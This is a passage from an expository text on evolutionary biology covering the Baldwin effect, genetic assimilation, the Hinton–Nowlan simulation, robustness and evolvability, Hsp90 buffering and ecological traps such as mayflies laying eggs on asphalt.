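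An earlier version of the paper, Robalino and Robson (2014), works out how much novelty this takes. In the two-player case, the number of rounds between new outcomes has to grow faster than the number of outcomes but more slowly than its cube. If new outcomes arrive more often than this, even sophisticated learners can't keep up, and if they arrive less often, naive learners eventually become familiar with most games. Between these limits, the sophisticated learners that make the best use of what they know take over, even if their ability puts them at a slight disadvantage in every game.

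The model has no rivals with a single fixed action, but in an unfamiliar game a naive learner follows an inherited rule based only on its own payoffs. The model's populations are large and players change partners every round, so no individual can influence what others learn about its type. In a small, stable group, an animal might gain by acting against its own preferences to mislead the others, which would again expose learners to exploitation.

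## The Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation

When members of a population can learn, what they learn during their lifetimes affects which of their genes spread. This influence on the direction or speed of genetic evolution is called the *Baldwin effect*. In a related process, *genetic assimilation*, selection causes a trait that once appeared only in response to an environmental cue to appear without it. Through either process, a trait that each generation once had to acquire can become innate.

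The Baldwin effect resembles the inheritance of acquired traits, the theory associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, but the mechanism is different. Suppose a thrush learns to break snail shells on a stone. If birds inherited acquired traits, its practice would make its chicks better at this from birth. In the Baldwin effect, thrushes whose genes make the skill easier to learn eat better and leave more chicks, but practice doesn't change what those chicks inherit. A biologist could tell the two theories apart by taking genetically identical thrushes, letting only some of them practice, and having foster parents raise all the chicks. Only Lamarck's theory predicts that the chicks of the practiced birds will be better at breaking shells.

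### Baldwin's proposal

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin set out the idea in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), and Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn proposed it independently the same year. Baldwin imagined animals that hold objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side, some of which discover that pressing the thumb against the fingers works better. If the new grip is useful enough, only the young that are plastic, intelligent or imitative enough to learn it survive. None of them has an instinct for it yet, but learning keeps the population alive long enough for inherited variations that make the grip easier, and eventually automatic, to appear and spread.

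The last step also assumes that instinct has some advantage over learning. If the learned grip is as good as an instinctive one, animals born with the instinct leave no more offspring than the others, and selection does not replace learning with instinct. Baldwin held that instincts keep some advantage over imitation, and avoiding the costs of learning is one such advantage. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* argues that the name covers more than one effect, and treats the benefits of plasticity and the benefits of rigidity separately. Lande's model of a sudden environmental shift has similar stages, in which plasticity rises quickly and genetic change then slowly replaces it.

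### Waddington's flies

In 1953, the British biologist Conrad Waddington published an experiment that produced genetic assimilation in the laboratory. His short report *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character* outlines the experiment. He took fruit flies of a wild stock from Edinburgh and kept the pupae at 40°C for four hours, about 21 to 23 hours after they had formed. About 40% of them grew wings with a broken or missing crossvein, a short vein that links two longer ones.

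Waddington then went on heating the pupae in every generation, breeding one line only from flies that had lost the crossvein and another only from flies that had kept it. After 15 generations, the heat produced the defect in over 90% of the flies in the first line and under 16% of those in the second. In the twelfth generation of the first line, flies without crossveins appeared even among those he had not heated.

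A follower of Lamarck could explain the rise, because the parents had acquired the defect. The fall is harder to explain that way, because the parents in the other line had not acquired anything, so the share of defective flies should have stayed at about 40%. It fell because the flies already differed genetically in how they responded to heat.

*Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes how selecting heated flies for a trait can make it more common in unheated flies too. A fly loses its crossvein if the concentration of some internal factor exceeds a threshold, and heat lowers the threshold. Suppose the concentrations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With heat, the threshold is 0.25, which 40% of flies exceed. Without heat, it is 4, which only about 3 flies in 100,000 exceed. If selection raises the mean to 1.53, 90% of heated flies lose the crossvein,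 and so do about 7 in 1,000 unheated ones. Without heat, a breeder selecting for the defect would have had almost no flies to start from.

Waddington attributed the result to genetic variation that the flies already carried. Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues later repeated his experiments with modern DNA sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive the process, according to Genes to Genomes, a blog of the Genetics Society of America. This finding would support Lamarck only if heat tended to cause the particular mutations that remove the crossvein.

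Waddington chose which flies would breed based on how they responded to heat. The flies learned nothing, and losing a crossvein did not help them. In Baldwin's proposal, by contrast, the individual's own adjustment keeps it alive. For a similar reason, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) warn against equating genetic assimilation with the Baldwin effect in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*.

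### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Baldwin could not estimate how much difference learning would make. The computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tried to do so in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, using a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, which is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Every other arrangement is equally useless, so nothing indicates whether an organism is close to the correct one.

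One gene controls each connection and comes in three forms, or alleles. One allele makes the connection right, another makes it wrong, and the third leaves it to learning. The 1,000 organisms in the first generation receive these alleles at random, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. Each organism then has up to 1,000 trials. In each trial it sets all its learnable connections at random, and it stops if the whole network is right. With *n* trials left over, its fitness is

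$$F = 1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

An organism born with all 20 connections right has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. A child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and the rest from the other. Its parents' learnable alleles remain learnable in the child, whatever settings the parents found.

If there were only right and wrong alleles, evolution would have to find one genotype among 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. A genotype with 19 right alleles would be no fitter than one with none. With learning, genotypes that have no wrong alleles tend to be fitter the more right alleles they have. Each right allele that replaces a learnable one halves the average number of trials needed to find the answer, so the organism is likely to have more trials left over. The fitness values below come from *The Puzzle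 of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993).

| Learnable alleles (the rest are right) | Average trials needed, if unlimited | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.39 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 20.00 |

Even with learning, a single wrong allele keeps an organism's fitness at 1. In the first generation, only about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong alleles, and these typically have about 13 learnable ones, which gives them an 11% chance of success. But an organism that succeeds early can have many times the fitness of the rest, so its genes spread fast. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong alleles are gone after about 20 generations.

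Twenty generations amount to 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so genotypes. But together they could make up to 20 million guesses, so learning reduces the number of organisms needed to find the right arrangement, not the number of guesses. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a guess takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism. The organism also has to recognize the right arrangement when it finds it, and they acknowledge that this ability must evolve before learning can guide evolution.

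Cooperation, like learning, can give partial solutions some value. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by putting organisms in groups of four that succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the right allele. The average number of right alleles per organism rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly, because a group whose members have 16 each already succeeds 97% of the time and has little to gain from more.

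### Why learnable alleles remain

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learnable alleles persisted at about 45% of the total. Hinton and Nowlan explain that a few trials are enough to set the last few connections, so selection only weakly favors fixing them genetically. In the table, an organism with one learnable allele has a fitness of 19.96, only 0.2% below the maximum.

Harvey found that weak selection only partly explains why learnable alleles persist. When he reran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations, learnable alleles ended up at between 6% and 20%, and he could not account for the original 45%. In 19 of the runs, at least one gene had become learnable in every organism. He traced this to the first successful organism, because half or more of the population's genes typically descended from it within about ten generations, including any learnable alleles it carried. By then selection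 was weak, so chance changes in frequency could carry a learnable allele to 100%, and without mutation the right allele could not come back.

Selection therefore didn't necessarily favor keeping the learnable alleles that remain at the end. Assimilation can also stop well before a behavior is fully innate if learning the rest takes very little effort.

### The same search without learning

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. They argued that even if the right genotype appeared, mating would break it up, leaving it with fewer than one right descendant on average. Santos and colleagues showed that this is wrong. If the right genotype mates with a random one that contributes *k* genes, all of those are right with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, and *k* is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 19. Since the right genotype has a fitness of 20,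 its expected number of right offspring is about

$$20 \times \frac{1}{19}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{2^{19}}\right) \approx 1.05$$

This is above 1, so the genotype tends to spread once it appears. It took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 simulated populations of 1,000 non-learners.

The correction matters less for the search. Such a population produces 150,000 organisms in 150 generations, and that many random draws from 1,048,576 genotypes would include the right one about 13% of the time. The populations without learning did about as well as this blind search. In Harvey's runs, successful learners typically emerged within 5 to 15 generations. Santos and colleagues also calculated that an infinite asexual population would need only about 15 generations without learning, but an infinite population contains the right genotype from the start.

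More seriously, real problems may not resemble this one. If partial solutions usually have some value, evolution can improve on them step by step without help from learning. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the Baldwin effect is of little interest in that case.

### When learning slows evolution

Learning can also weaken selection on genetic differences. If a poorly adapted animal can learn to behave almost as well as a well-adapted one, the two leave almost the same number of offspring.

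In 1994, Daniel Papaj simulated this in insects adapting to a single host plant. An insect inherits a response *x* between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and each learning trial closes part of the remaining gap. After *t* trials its response is

$$z(t) = 1 - (1-x)e^{-Lt}$$

where *L* is the speed of learning. Its fitness is 1 − (1 − *z̄*)², where *z̄* is its average response over its life. If *L* is 0.06 and the insect has 100 trials, learning reduces the average gap to about a sixth of the inherited one. Papaj concluded that learning slows evolution, the opposite of Hinton and Nowlan's conclusion.

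Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, found a condition that explains both results. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, restate it with a *gain function*, the fitness of a genotype with learning divided by its fitness without:

$$g(x) = \frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)}$$

Learning speeds evolution if *g* increases with the genotype's quality and slows it if *g* decreases. The reason is easiest to see with two genotypes, where *x*<sub>2</sub> is the better one:

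$$\frac{f_l(x_2)}{f_l(x_1)} = \frac{f(x_2)}{f(x_1)} \times \frac{g(x_2)}{g(x_1)}$$

Learning multiplies the better genotype's relative advantage by the ratio of its gain to the other genotype's, so the advantage grows if the better genotype gains proportionally more and shrinks if it gains proportionally less. The table shows this calculation for two genotypes from each simulation. The calculation for Hinton and Nowlan's simulation assumes that, without learning, at least one learnable connection stays in the wrong position.

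| Simulation | Genotype | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan | 12 learnable alleles | 1 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Hinton and Nowlan | 10 learnable alleles | 1 | 7.87 | 7.87 |
| Papaj | *x* = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.982 | 2.73 |
| Papaj | *x* = 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 1.19 |

Suppose we compare two genotypes in each simulation, both starting at half the population, after one generation of selection. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the better genotype is still at 50% without learning but reaches 71% with it, a *speeding effect*. In Papaj's simulation, the better genotype reaches 70% without learning but only 50.3% with it, a *hiding effect*.

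The condition depends on proportional gains in fitness, and the genotype with the larger absolute gain can have the smaller proportional one. Paenke and colleagues use an S-shaped fitness function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), and assume that learning raises every individual's trait value, *z*, by 0.25. Learning then raises fitness from 0.047 to 0.060 for a genotype at −3, and from 0.119 to 0.148 for a better one at −2. The better genotype gains more than twice as much in absolute terms, but its proportional gain is 24%, compared with 27% for the other, so learning slows evolution.

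The effect can also reverse as a population evolves. When Paenke and colleagues let learning help better genotypes more, the learning population at first evolved faster than the nonlearning one, then more slowly as both approached the top of the curve. The condition applies to a population climbing a single slope, not to one that has to cross a valley of lower fitness to reach a higher peak. It also doesn't cover survival. Learning can slow genetic change and still be the reason a population in a new environment survives long enough to evolve.

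### Selecting flies for orange or pineapple

Mery and Kawecki tested the effect of learning on inherited preferences in their 2004 experiment, with the same two fruit jellies as in their earlier work. This time, the right fruit for a given line of flies never changed. They used four selection regimes:

- **Innate Orange:** the next generation always came from eggs laid on orange, and neither jelly was ever bitter.
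- **Learning Orange:** the eggs again came from orange, but for the first three hours the pineapple jelly contained quinine, so the flies could learn to avoid it.
- **Innate Pineapple:** the eggs always came from pineapple, without quinine.
- **Learning Pineapple:** the eggs came from pineapple, and the orange jelly contained quinine for the first three hours.

The procedure was otherwise the same as before, and only the eggs from the last three of the nine hours still counted. The control regime was also the same. Each regime started with eight lines.

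At generations 23 and 46, they tested three samples of flies from every line. One was tested without quinine to measure inherited preference, one with quinine in the orange, and one with quinine in the pineapple. At generation 27, the insecticide accident killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines, including four of the eight in each pineapple regime, so the results from generation 46 come from far fewer lines. The accident also cut one surviving line to about 20 adults.

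Learning evolved even though the same choice was always right. The Learning Pineapple lines responded to quinine at generation 23, and both Learning regimes did at generation 46. The Innate and control lines showed no detectable response at either point. In the two-action model, learning has no value when the ancestral choice is always right, because the model's fixed animals always make that choice. These flies, however, inherited only a mild preference and laid many of their eggs on the wrong fruit, so learning could correct some of those mistakes. Papaj's model had predicted this advantage, which disappears in the model once the inherited preference is perfect. After almost 50 generations, the flies were still far from a perfect preference.

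The inherited preferences changed as follows by generation 23, in the figures that Paenke and colleagues give.

| Regime | Eggs on the favored fruit at the start | At generation 23, without quinine |
|---|---|---|
| Innate Orange | 58% | 72% |
| Learning Orange | 58% | 66% |
| Innate Pineapple | 42% | 48% |
| Learning Pineapple | 42% | 55% |

The opportunity to learn slowed the change toward orange and sped up the change toward pineapple. Both differences were statistically significant at generation 23. At generation 46, the orange difference was still significant, but the pineapple difference was significant only when Mery and Kawecki included eggs from the middle three hours. Even so, all four surviving Learning Pineapple lines preferred pineapple more than any Innate Pineapple line did.

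Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, suggests that the fruits differed because experience changes behavior most in flies without a strong preference. For example, learning might raise inherited preferences of 40% and 45% to 44% and 51%, which widens the gap between them. It might raise preferences of 55% and 60% to 61% and 64%, which narrows the gap. Flies selected for pineapple started on the low side, and flies selected for orange started on the high side. Paenke and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with a gain function of this shape, but they chose the shape with the fly results in mind, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation.

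One of Kawecki's reasons also fits this experiment poorly. He argues that an animal with a strong preference for the wrong food rarely tries the right one and so doesn't discover that it is better. But these flies learned from the bitterness of the wrong food, and a fly that preferred that food would taste it more often. His other reason, that a strong preference is hard to override, could still apply.

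During the hours when their eggs counted toward selection, Learning Pineapple flies responded clearly to bitter pineapple but showed no detectable response to bitter orange, which they had experienced in every generation of selection. Mery and Kawecki suggest that a few flies may have responded too weakly to affect the average detectably, or that the response was stronger early in the experiment. They also consider other causes of the faster change, such as the flies' tendency to lay eggs where others have laid them. The experiment shows that the chance to learn can affect the evolution of inherited preferences in either direction, but it does not establish the mechanism.

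### Evidence from nature

Kawecki calls the fly experiment the first direct demonstration of the Baldwin effect, yet Santos and colleagues wrote ten years later that there was no clear empirical evidence for such effects. They disagree partly about definitions. Santos and colleagues require that plasticity first be crucial in establishing the population and that the acquired trait then come under genetic control. Mery and Kawecki bred every generation from a fixed number of eggs, so their flies did not need to learn for the population to survive.

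Outside the laboratory, biologists usually look for a broader pattern, in which a trait starts as a plastic response and selection later refines it or makes it innate. Levis and Pfennig (2016) reviewed this "plasticity-first" hypothesis and found some support in natural systems, but too few studies to settle how much plasticity contributes to adaptation. There is not yet enough evidence to estimate how often assimilation happens.

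A convincing case for genetic assimilation requires evidence that the ancestors produced the trait only in response to a cue, that their descendants produce it without the cue, and that selection caused the change. The ancestors are usually gone, so biologists must substitute living relatives in something like the ancestral environment. Even then, the response to the cue may have been lost without selection for the trait, because mutations can disable a response that a population no longer uses. The response may also still exist, as it did in parasitic wasps that seemed unable to make fat until Visser and colleagues raised them on lean hosts.

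## Canalization and evolvability: does robust behavior prevent later change?

Genetic assimilation can leave a population with a trait that appears with or without its original cue, and such a trait might then be hard to change again. Biologists call a trait's evolved insensitivity to disturbance *canalization*, a term Waddington introduced in 1942. In his later paper on crossveins, *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) describes how development produces more or less normal organs despite slight abnormalities in the genotype or the environment.

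Those two kinds of disturbance need separate tests. A trait is canalized against the environment if one genotype produces it in many environments, which gives a flat reaction norm. It is canalized against mutation, or *mutationally robust*, if many genotypes produce it in the same environment.

A trait can be stable against one factor and respond to another, so canalization is not simply the opposite of plasticity. Waddington's original flies all had normal crossveins whether he raised them at 18°C or 25°C, yet his brief heat treatment removed the vein in many of them. Breeding from the flies that responded to heat weakened the canalization. In one of the resulting lines, 1% of flies lacked normal crossveins at 25°C and 46% at 18°C.

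The threshold model of the crossvein shows how this can happen. If the average fly is four standard deviations below the threshold, moving the average up by half a standard deviation raises the share of defective flies from about 0.003% to 0.02%, an increase too small to notice. If the average fly is only half a standard deviation below, the same change raises the share from 31% to 50%. The effect is the same whether genes or temperature caused the change. Flies far from the threshold can therefore differ genetically and still look alike. Biologists call such differences *cryptic genetic variation*.

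### The apparent trade-off

*Evolvability* is a population or lineage's ability to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Robustness seems to reduce it because when most mutations leave a trait unchanged, few can improve it.

Traits that have stayed the same for a long time are weak evidence that robustness prevents later change. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long their necks, while the number in birds varies widely. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, cite a proposal that changing the number in mammals has harmful side effects. If so, variants do arise, and selection removes them. Horseshoe crabs have changed little since the Jurassic, and biologists don't know whether selection or low evolvability is the reason. To measure evolvability, a researcher has to count the variants that mutation can produce before selection acts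 on them.

### Networks of genotypes

Andreas Wagner (2008) argued in *Robustness and evolvability* that the trade-off between the two holds for a single genotype but not for a phenotype that many genotypes share. Suppose each genotype in a beetle species can mutate in four ways, and that one genotype makes beetles brown while three make them gray.

| Genotype | Color | Mutations that keep the color | New colors one mutation away |
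|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Brown | None | a, b, c, d |
| G1 | Gray | One, to G2 | a, b, c |
| G2 | Gray | Two, to G1 and G3 | d, e |
| G3 | Gray | One, to G2 | f, g, h |

A brown beetle can have offspring of four new colors, and a gray beetle of only two or three. But a gray lineage can drift from genotype G1 to G2 and on to G3 without changing color. Biologists call a set of genotypes connected in this way a *neutral network*. A gray population spread over all three genotypes can produce eight new colors, twice as many as a brown one. Spreading out helps only if the genotypes can mutate to different colors.

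Wagner tested the idea on RNA, a chain molecule whose folded shape a computer can predict from its sequence. He treated the sequence as the genotype and the shape as the phenotype, and used chains of 30 units, so each sequence had 90 possible single mutations. Among 75,000 sequences, the more robust ones had fewer new shapes one mutation away (a rank correlation of −0.64). But when he compared 25,000 shapes, he found that the more robust ones had more new shapes one mutation away from at least one of their sequences (a correlation of 0.55).

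The networks are too large to search completely, because even a shape that turns up once in a million random sequences is shared by about a trillion sequences. Wagner therefore sampled 100 sequences per shape, counted the new shapes near them, and multiplied that count by how common the original shape was. Robust shapes tend to be common, so this multiplication probably produces part of the positive correlation.

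Wagner's simulations of evolving populations avoid that problem. Each population had 500 sequences, every sequence mutated once per generation, and copies of the survivors replaced any mutant that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust shape had an average of 2,118 new shapes one mutation away, against 874 for populations with a rare, less robust one. More of the robust populations' mutants survived, so these populations became more varied. When he repeated the simulation with 4,000 shapes, the number of new shapes within reach correlated only modestly (0.27) with how common the original shape was.

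More variety did not make it easier to find one particular shape. Wagner followed random mutations from a starting sequence until they produced a target shape, and the starting sequence's robustness made almost no difference to how long this took. A typical search passed through 63 other shapes first, so the starting point soon stopped mattering.

In *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, Wei and Zhang show mathematically that a phenotype's expected evolvability rises with its expected robustness if genotypes map to phenotypes at random. But development is not random, and in *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, Syrowatka concludes from her own models that the relationship between robustness and evolvability depends on the mechanisms that shape how genotypes map to phenotypes.

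### How much robustness is best

A population with new phenotypes within reach can still adapt slowly. In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) modeled how long a population takes to produce the phenotype that is best after the environment changes. Each offspring mutates with probability μ. A fraction *q* of mutations are neutral, so *q* measures robustness. The rest change the phenotype to one of the *K* that the genotype can reach, out of *P* alternatives. A neutral mutation gives the genotype a new random set of *K* reachable phenotypes. Before the environment changes, all the alternatives are lethal.

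An individual is "adaptable" if the new best phenotype is among its *K*, which has a probability of *K*/*P*. The chance that an adaptable individual's offspring has that phenotype is

$$\frac{\mu(1-q)}{K}$$

Robustness lowers this chance. But it also lets the population accumulate more genotypes, each with its own chance of being adaptable.

Suppose *K* is 5 and *P* is 100. A population with a single genotype has a 5% chance of being adaptable, while one with 20 independent genotypes has a 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, chance of containing an adaptable individual. If *q* is 0, neutral genotypes never accumulate, and 95% of populations cannot reach the best phenotype. If *q* is 1, no mutation changes the phenotype. Adaptation is fastest at intermediate values of *q*, and the best level of robustness rises as *K*/*P* falls. If *K* equals *P*, every individual is already adaptable, and robustness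 only slows adaptation.

The effect of robustness also depends on population size and mutation rate. A large population, or one that mutates often, contains many genotypes even when robustness is low, so extra robustness is more likely to slow adaptation. But when Draghi and colleagues measured evolvability as the number of different phenotypes that mutation produces in each generation, they found that robustness was more likely to help in large populations and at high mutation rates.

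For RNA chains of 40 units, the researchers estimated that *K* is about 19 and *P* is more than 60,000, so some robustness should speed adaptation. Their simulated RNA populations behaved as the model predicted. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which genetically robust viruses evolved heat tolerance more readily than less robust ones. Draghi and colleagues call for experiments over a broad range of robustness, because comparing only high and low levels can't show whether an intermediate level would have been better still.

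Robustness can also make it harder for a fixed strategy to become plastic. Draghi (2019) simulated populations that started with a fixed phenotype in an environment where plasticity would have been useful. The populations tended to evolve robustness to noise in development, and the robust genotypes were then less able to evolve adaptive plasticity. This may be because a developmental system that dampens small internal fluctuations also dampens a weak new response to a cue.

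### Exposing hidden variation

Selection can't act on cryptic variation until something exposes it. The loss of Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins fold, may do so. In 1998, Rutherford and Lindquist reported that impairing Hsp90 in fruit flies, with a mutation or a drug, produced abnormal eyes, wings and legs. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues note in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (2024) that the defects depended on the flies' genetic background, with eye defects in one strain and wing defects in another. So the flies already carried the genetic differences, and Hsp90 had been hiding their effects. After selective breeding, some of the traits appeared even in flies with working Hsp90, as in genetic assimilation.

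Heat and other stresses damage proteins, which can leave too little Hsp90 for the other proteins that need it. Stress could therefore expose hidden variation just when a population needs to adapt. In UChicago Medicine's *First molecular mechanism for promoting evolutionary change* (1998), Lindquist presented this as an explanation of how species that had long kept the same form could evolve new traits.

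This helps only if some of the exposed traits are useful. In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the vast majority of such traits found in animals are harmful. The deformed eyes from the 1998 experiment gave flies no advantage in any environment researchers tested.

Sayed and colleagues found a better case in red flour beetles. When they suppressed the beetles' main Hsp90 gene, some of the second-generation offspring had small eyes with about 75% fewer facets. A chemical that blocks Hsp90 produced the same trait. The trait persisted in later generations without further treatment, and the researchers traced it to the gene *atonal*. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring, while pairs of their normal-eyed siblings averaged 18.3. With ordinary days and nights, the averages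 were 21.0 and 20.4, which was not a significant difference.

A trait hidden by Hsp90 can therefore be useful in some conditions, but because the researchers impaired Hsp90 themselves and then chose the lighting, the experiment does not show that natural stress exposes such traits when they are useful.

The beetle experiments also don't show what Hsp90 evolved to do. Tawfeeq and colleagues report the objection that disabling almost any gene might expose some hidden variation, since genes interact so widely. They reserve the term "buffer gene" for genes that affect an exceptionally broad range of variants and don't assume that selection favored the buffering. Behavior can be buffered too. *Hsp90 buffers behavioral variability by regulating Pdf transcription in clock neurons* links the protein to daily activity rhythms, which are found in nearly all fruit flies but only 30–50% of flour beetles.

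### Can selection favor evolvability?

Draghi and Wagner (2008) (Günter Wagner, not Andreas) argue that selection can favor a mutation that makes future adaptation easier, even if it does nothing for its bearer now. They say this requires no foresight, because selection always works from the past, and what matters is how well past environments predict future ones. They also argue that evolvability can evolve without competition between whole populations. In an asexual population, for instance, a gene that makes useful mutations more likely is inherited together with the mutations it helps to produce, so it spreads with them.

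Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tested whether selection could do this in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One type of cell makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of its liquid, and another type makes none. The researchers required lineages, in four groups of eight, to evolve repeatedly from one type to the other and back. Each round started from a single cell's descendants, so the lineage had to produce the other type through new mutations. If a lineage failed within the time allowed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving one.

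One group died out. In two others, lineages with broken DNA repair took over, which raised mutation rates across the genome about 300-fold and 350-fold. In the fourth group, the mutation rate of a single gene rose about 10,000-fold, while the general rate stayed the same.

That gene suppresses cellulose production. Copying errors can duplicate a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy garbles the gene and switches cellulose on. Losing that copy, or gaining two more to make 21 extra letters, restores the gene and switches cellulose off. Each additional copy makes further errors more likely. As lineages came to rely on this switch, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per transition.

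Only this one gene mutated faster, but the switch seems to have helped the bacteria adapt in other ways too. Of the mat-forming lineages that changed type through the repeat, 21% picked up other mutations at the same time, compared with 6% of those that changed type in another way. Of the extra mutations the researchers tested, some raised fitness. Barnett and colleagues suggest that when cells switch type early, other useful mutations have more time to spread.

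The bacteria produced both types by mutation, and selection kept the suitable one. Unlike a plastic organism, they did not sense which type they would need.

The switch also evolved further when the environment changed faster. The researchers took bacteria with one extra copy, reduced the population size 30-fold, and selected for a new type every 24 hours. Every lineage that made its first change by losing the extra copy died out at the next change. The survivors had gained copies instead, and after ten transitions they averaged eight extra copies, with as many as 16 in some lineages.

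The experiment shows that selection can favor evolvability, but the conditions were designed for it. The same two challenges kept returning, and lineages that failed them always died. Barnett and colleagues call the regime "contrived" and think such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature. They see a close parallel in disease-causing bacteria, which face recurring attacks by the immune system and have many genes with similar mutation-prone repeats.

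The argument that evolvability is a by-product is stronger when evolvability comes from robustness. An organism that copes better with heat or hunger benefits immediately, and the same mechanisms may also protect it against mutations. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* supports this with data on nearly all of yeast's non-essential genes. Deleting a gene generally had related effects on the cell's robustness to mutation, environmental change and random noise. Selection for coping with the environment could therefore produce mutational robustness, and with it a store of hidden variation, even if neither was useful in itself.

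Selection can also favor mutational robustness more directly. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, evolved proteins in the laboratory under the same selection and mutation rate but in populations of different sizes. Proteins in the larger, more varied population tended to become more robust. In such a population, a robust protein leaves more working descendants because fewer of its mutants fail. This advantage doesn't depend on future environmental change, so any gain in evolvability is still a side effect.

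Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection*, argues that a mutation can raise both present fitness and evolvability, so selection for the immediate benefit is enough to spread it. Something like this happened early in the bacterial experiment. Before the seven-letter repeat took over, a series of mutations had made cells read the gene about 30 times as actively. Each mutation spread because it produced the type of cell needed then, but reading a gene more often also makes copying errors in it more likely. Selection between cells had therefore made the gene more likely to mutate as a side effect, and selection between lineages then built on that tendency.

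## Evolutionary traps: when a reliable cue becomes misleading

An animal usually has to choose before it can know the outcome. A bird looking for a nest site can't see how many of its chicks will survive there, so it relies on cues that predicted success for its ancestors, such as the density of shrubs. If the environment changes suddenly, the cue may no longer predict success. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call it an *evolutionary trap* when organisms respond to a formerly reliable cue and survive or reproduce less well as a result. For example, newly hatched sea turtles find the sea at night by heading for the light of the open horizon, and lights on beachfront buildings can send them inland. An *ecological trap* is an evolutionary trap in which the choice is about where to live.

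In the two-action model, the cue's reliability has fallen below one half, so an animal would be better off doing the opposite of what the cue indicates.

### Showing that a trap exists

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, require evidence of three things to show that an ecological trap exists. The animals must prefer one habitat or find both equally attractive, some measure of fitness must differ between the habitats, and fitness must be lower in the preferred habitat, or in either one if the animals have no preference. They call the trap a *severe trap* if the animals prefer the worse habitat and an *equal-preference trap* if they find both equally attractive.

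The difference matters most when the bad habitat is small. Suppose it covers 10% of the land, and animals average 0.5 surviving offspring there and 1.2 elsewhere. If they settle at random, the population averages 1.13 and grows. If the bad habitat attracts 80% of them, the average is 0.64 and the population shrinks quickly.

A trap can arise when the cue gets stronger, the habitat gets worse, or both. For instance, if foresters spray a wood with insecticide, the leaves stay green, but a bird that uses green leaves as a sign of insects will go hungry.

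Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that presented evidence of an ecological trap or had been cited as doing so. Only eight measured preference in a reasonable way, and only five met all three criteria. Many of the others took crowding as a sign of preference, but dominant animals can keep others out of the best habitat and crowd them into a worse one. Even a real preference doesn't show a trap unless fitness is lower in the preferred habitat. Female goldeneye ducks, for example, preferred nest sites near the forest edge and the shore but suffered no detectable loss of fitness there. Robertson and Hutto conclude that traps are either rare or hard to detect.

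### Mayflies on asphalt

One of the strongest cases in their review is the mayfly, an insect that lives only briefly as an adult and lays its eggs on water. For *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (1998), Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics watched six species at a mountain creek near Budapest. Many of the insects mated above a dry road beside the creek and laid their eggs on it. A female's egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those laid on asphalt die.

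The researchers suspected that the mayflies were responding to polarized light. Light reflected from a smooth horizontal surface such as water tends to vibrate horizontally, and many water insects use this to find water. To test this, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a small square of each in 30 seconds. At the peak of one evening, 166 mayflies of one species landed on the square of shiny black plastic and none landed on the white plastic or the aluminum foil.

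| Surface | Degree of polarization | Mayflies' response |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | Landed in large numbers |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | Swarmed, mated and laid eggs |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | A few landed |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | Very few landed |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | Very few landed |
| Aluminum foil | 3% | Very few landed |

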